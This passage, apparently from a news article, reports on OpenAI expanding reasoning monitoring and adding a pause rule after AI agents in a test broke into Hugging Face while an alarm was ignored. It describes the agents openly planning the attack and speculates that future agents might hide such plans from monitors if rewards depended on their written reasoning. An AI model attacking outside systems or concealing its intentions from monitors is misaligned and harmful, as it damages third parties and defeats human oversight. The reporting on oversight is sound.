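OpenAI is also extending automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, where it had been patchy. It says that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But responders had already received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. A more important change may be a new rule that staff on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false.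 Previously, somebody had to make the case for stopping, just as some Starliner engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe.

This kind of monitoring works only if models keep writing down what they intend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so very openly, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. OpenAI also plans to use rewards to discourage misaligned behaviour in more of its training. If those rewards ever depended on the written reasoning, by design or through a leak like Anthropic's, the next group of agents might plan an attack without mentioning it.
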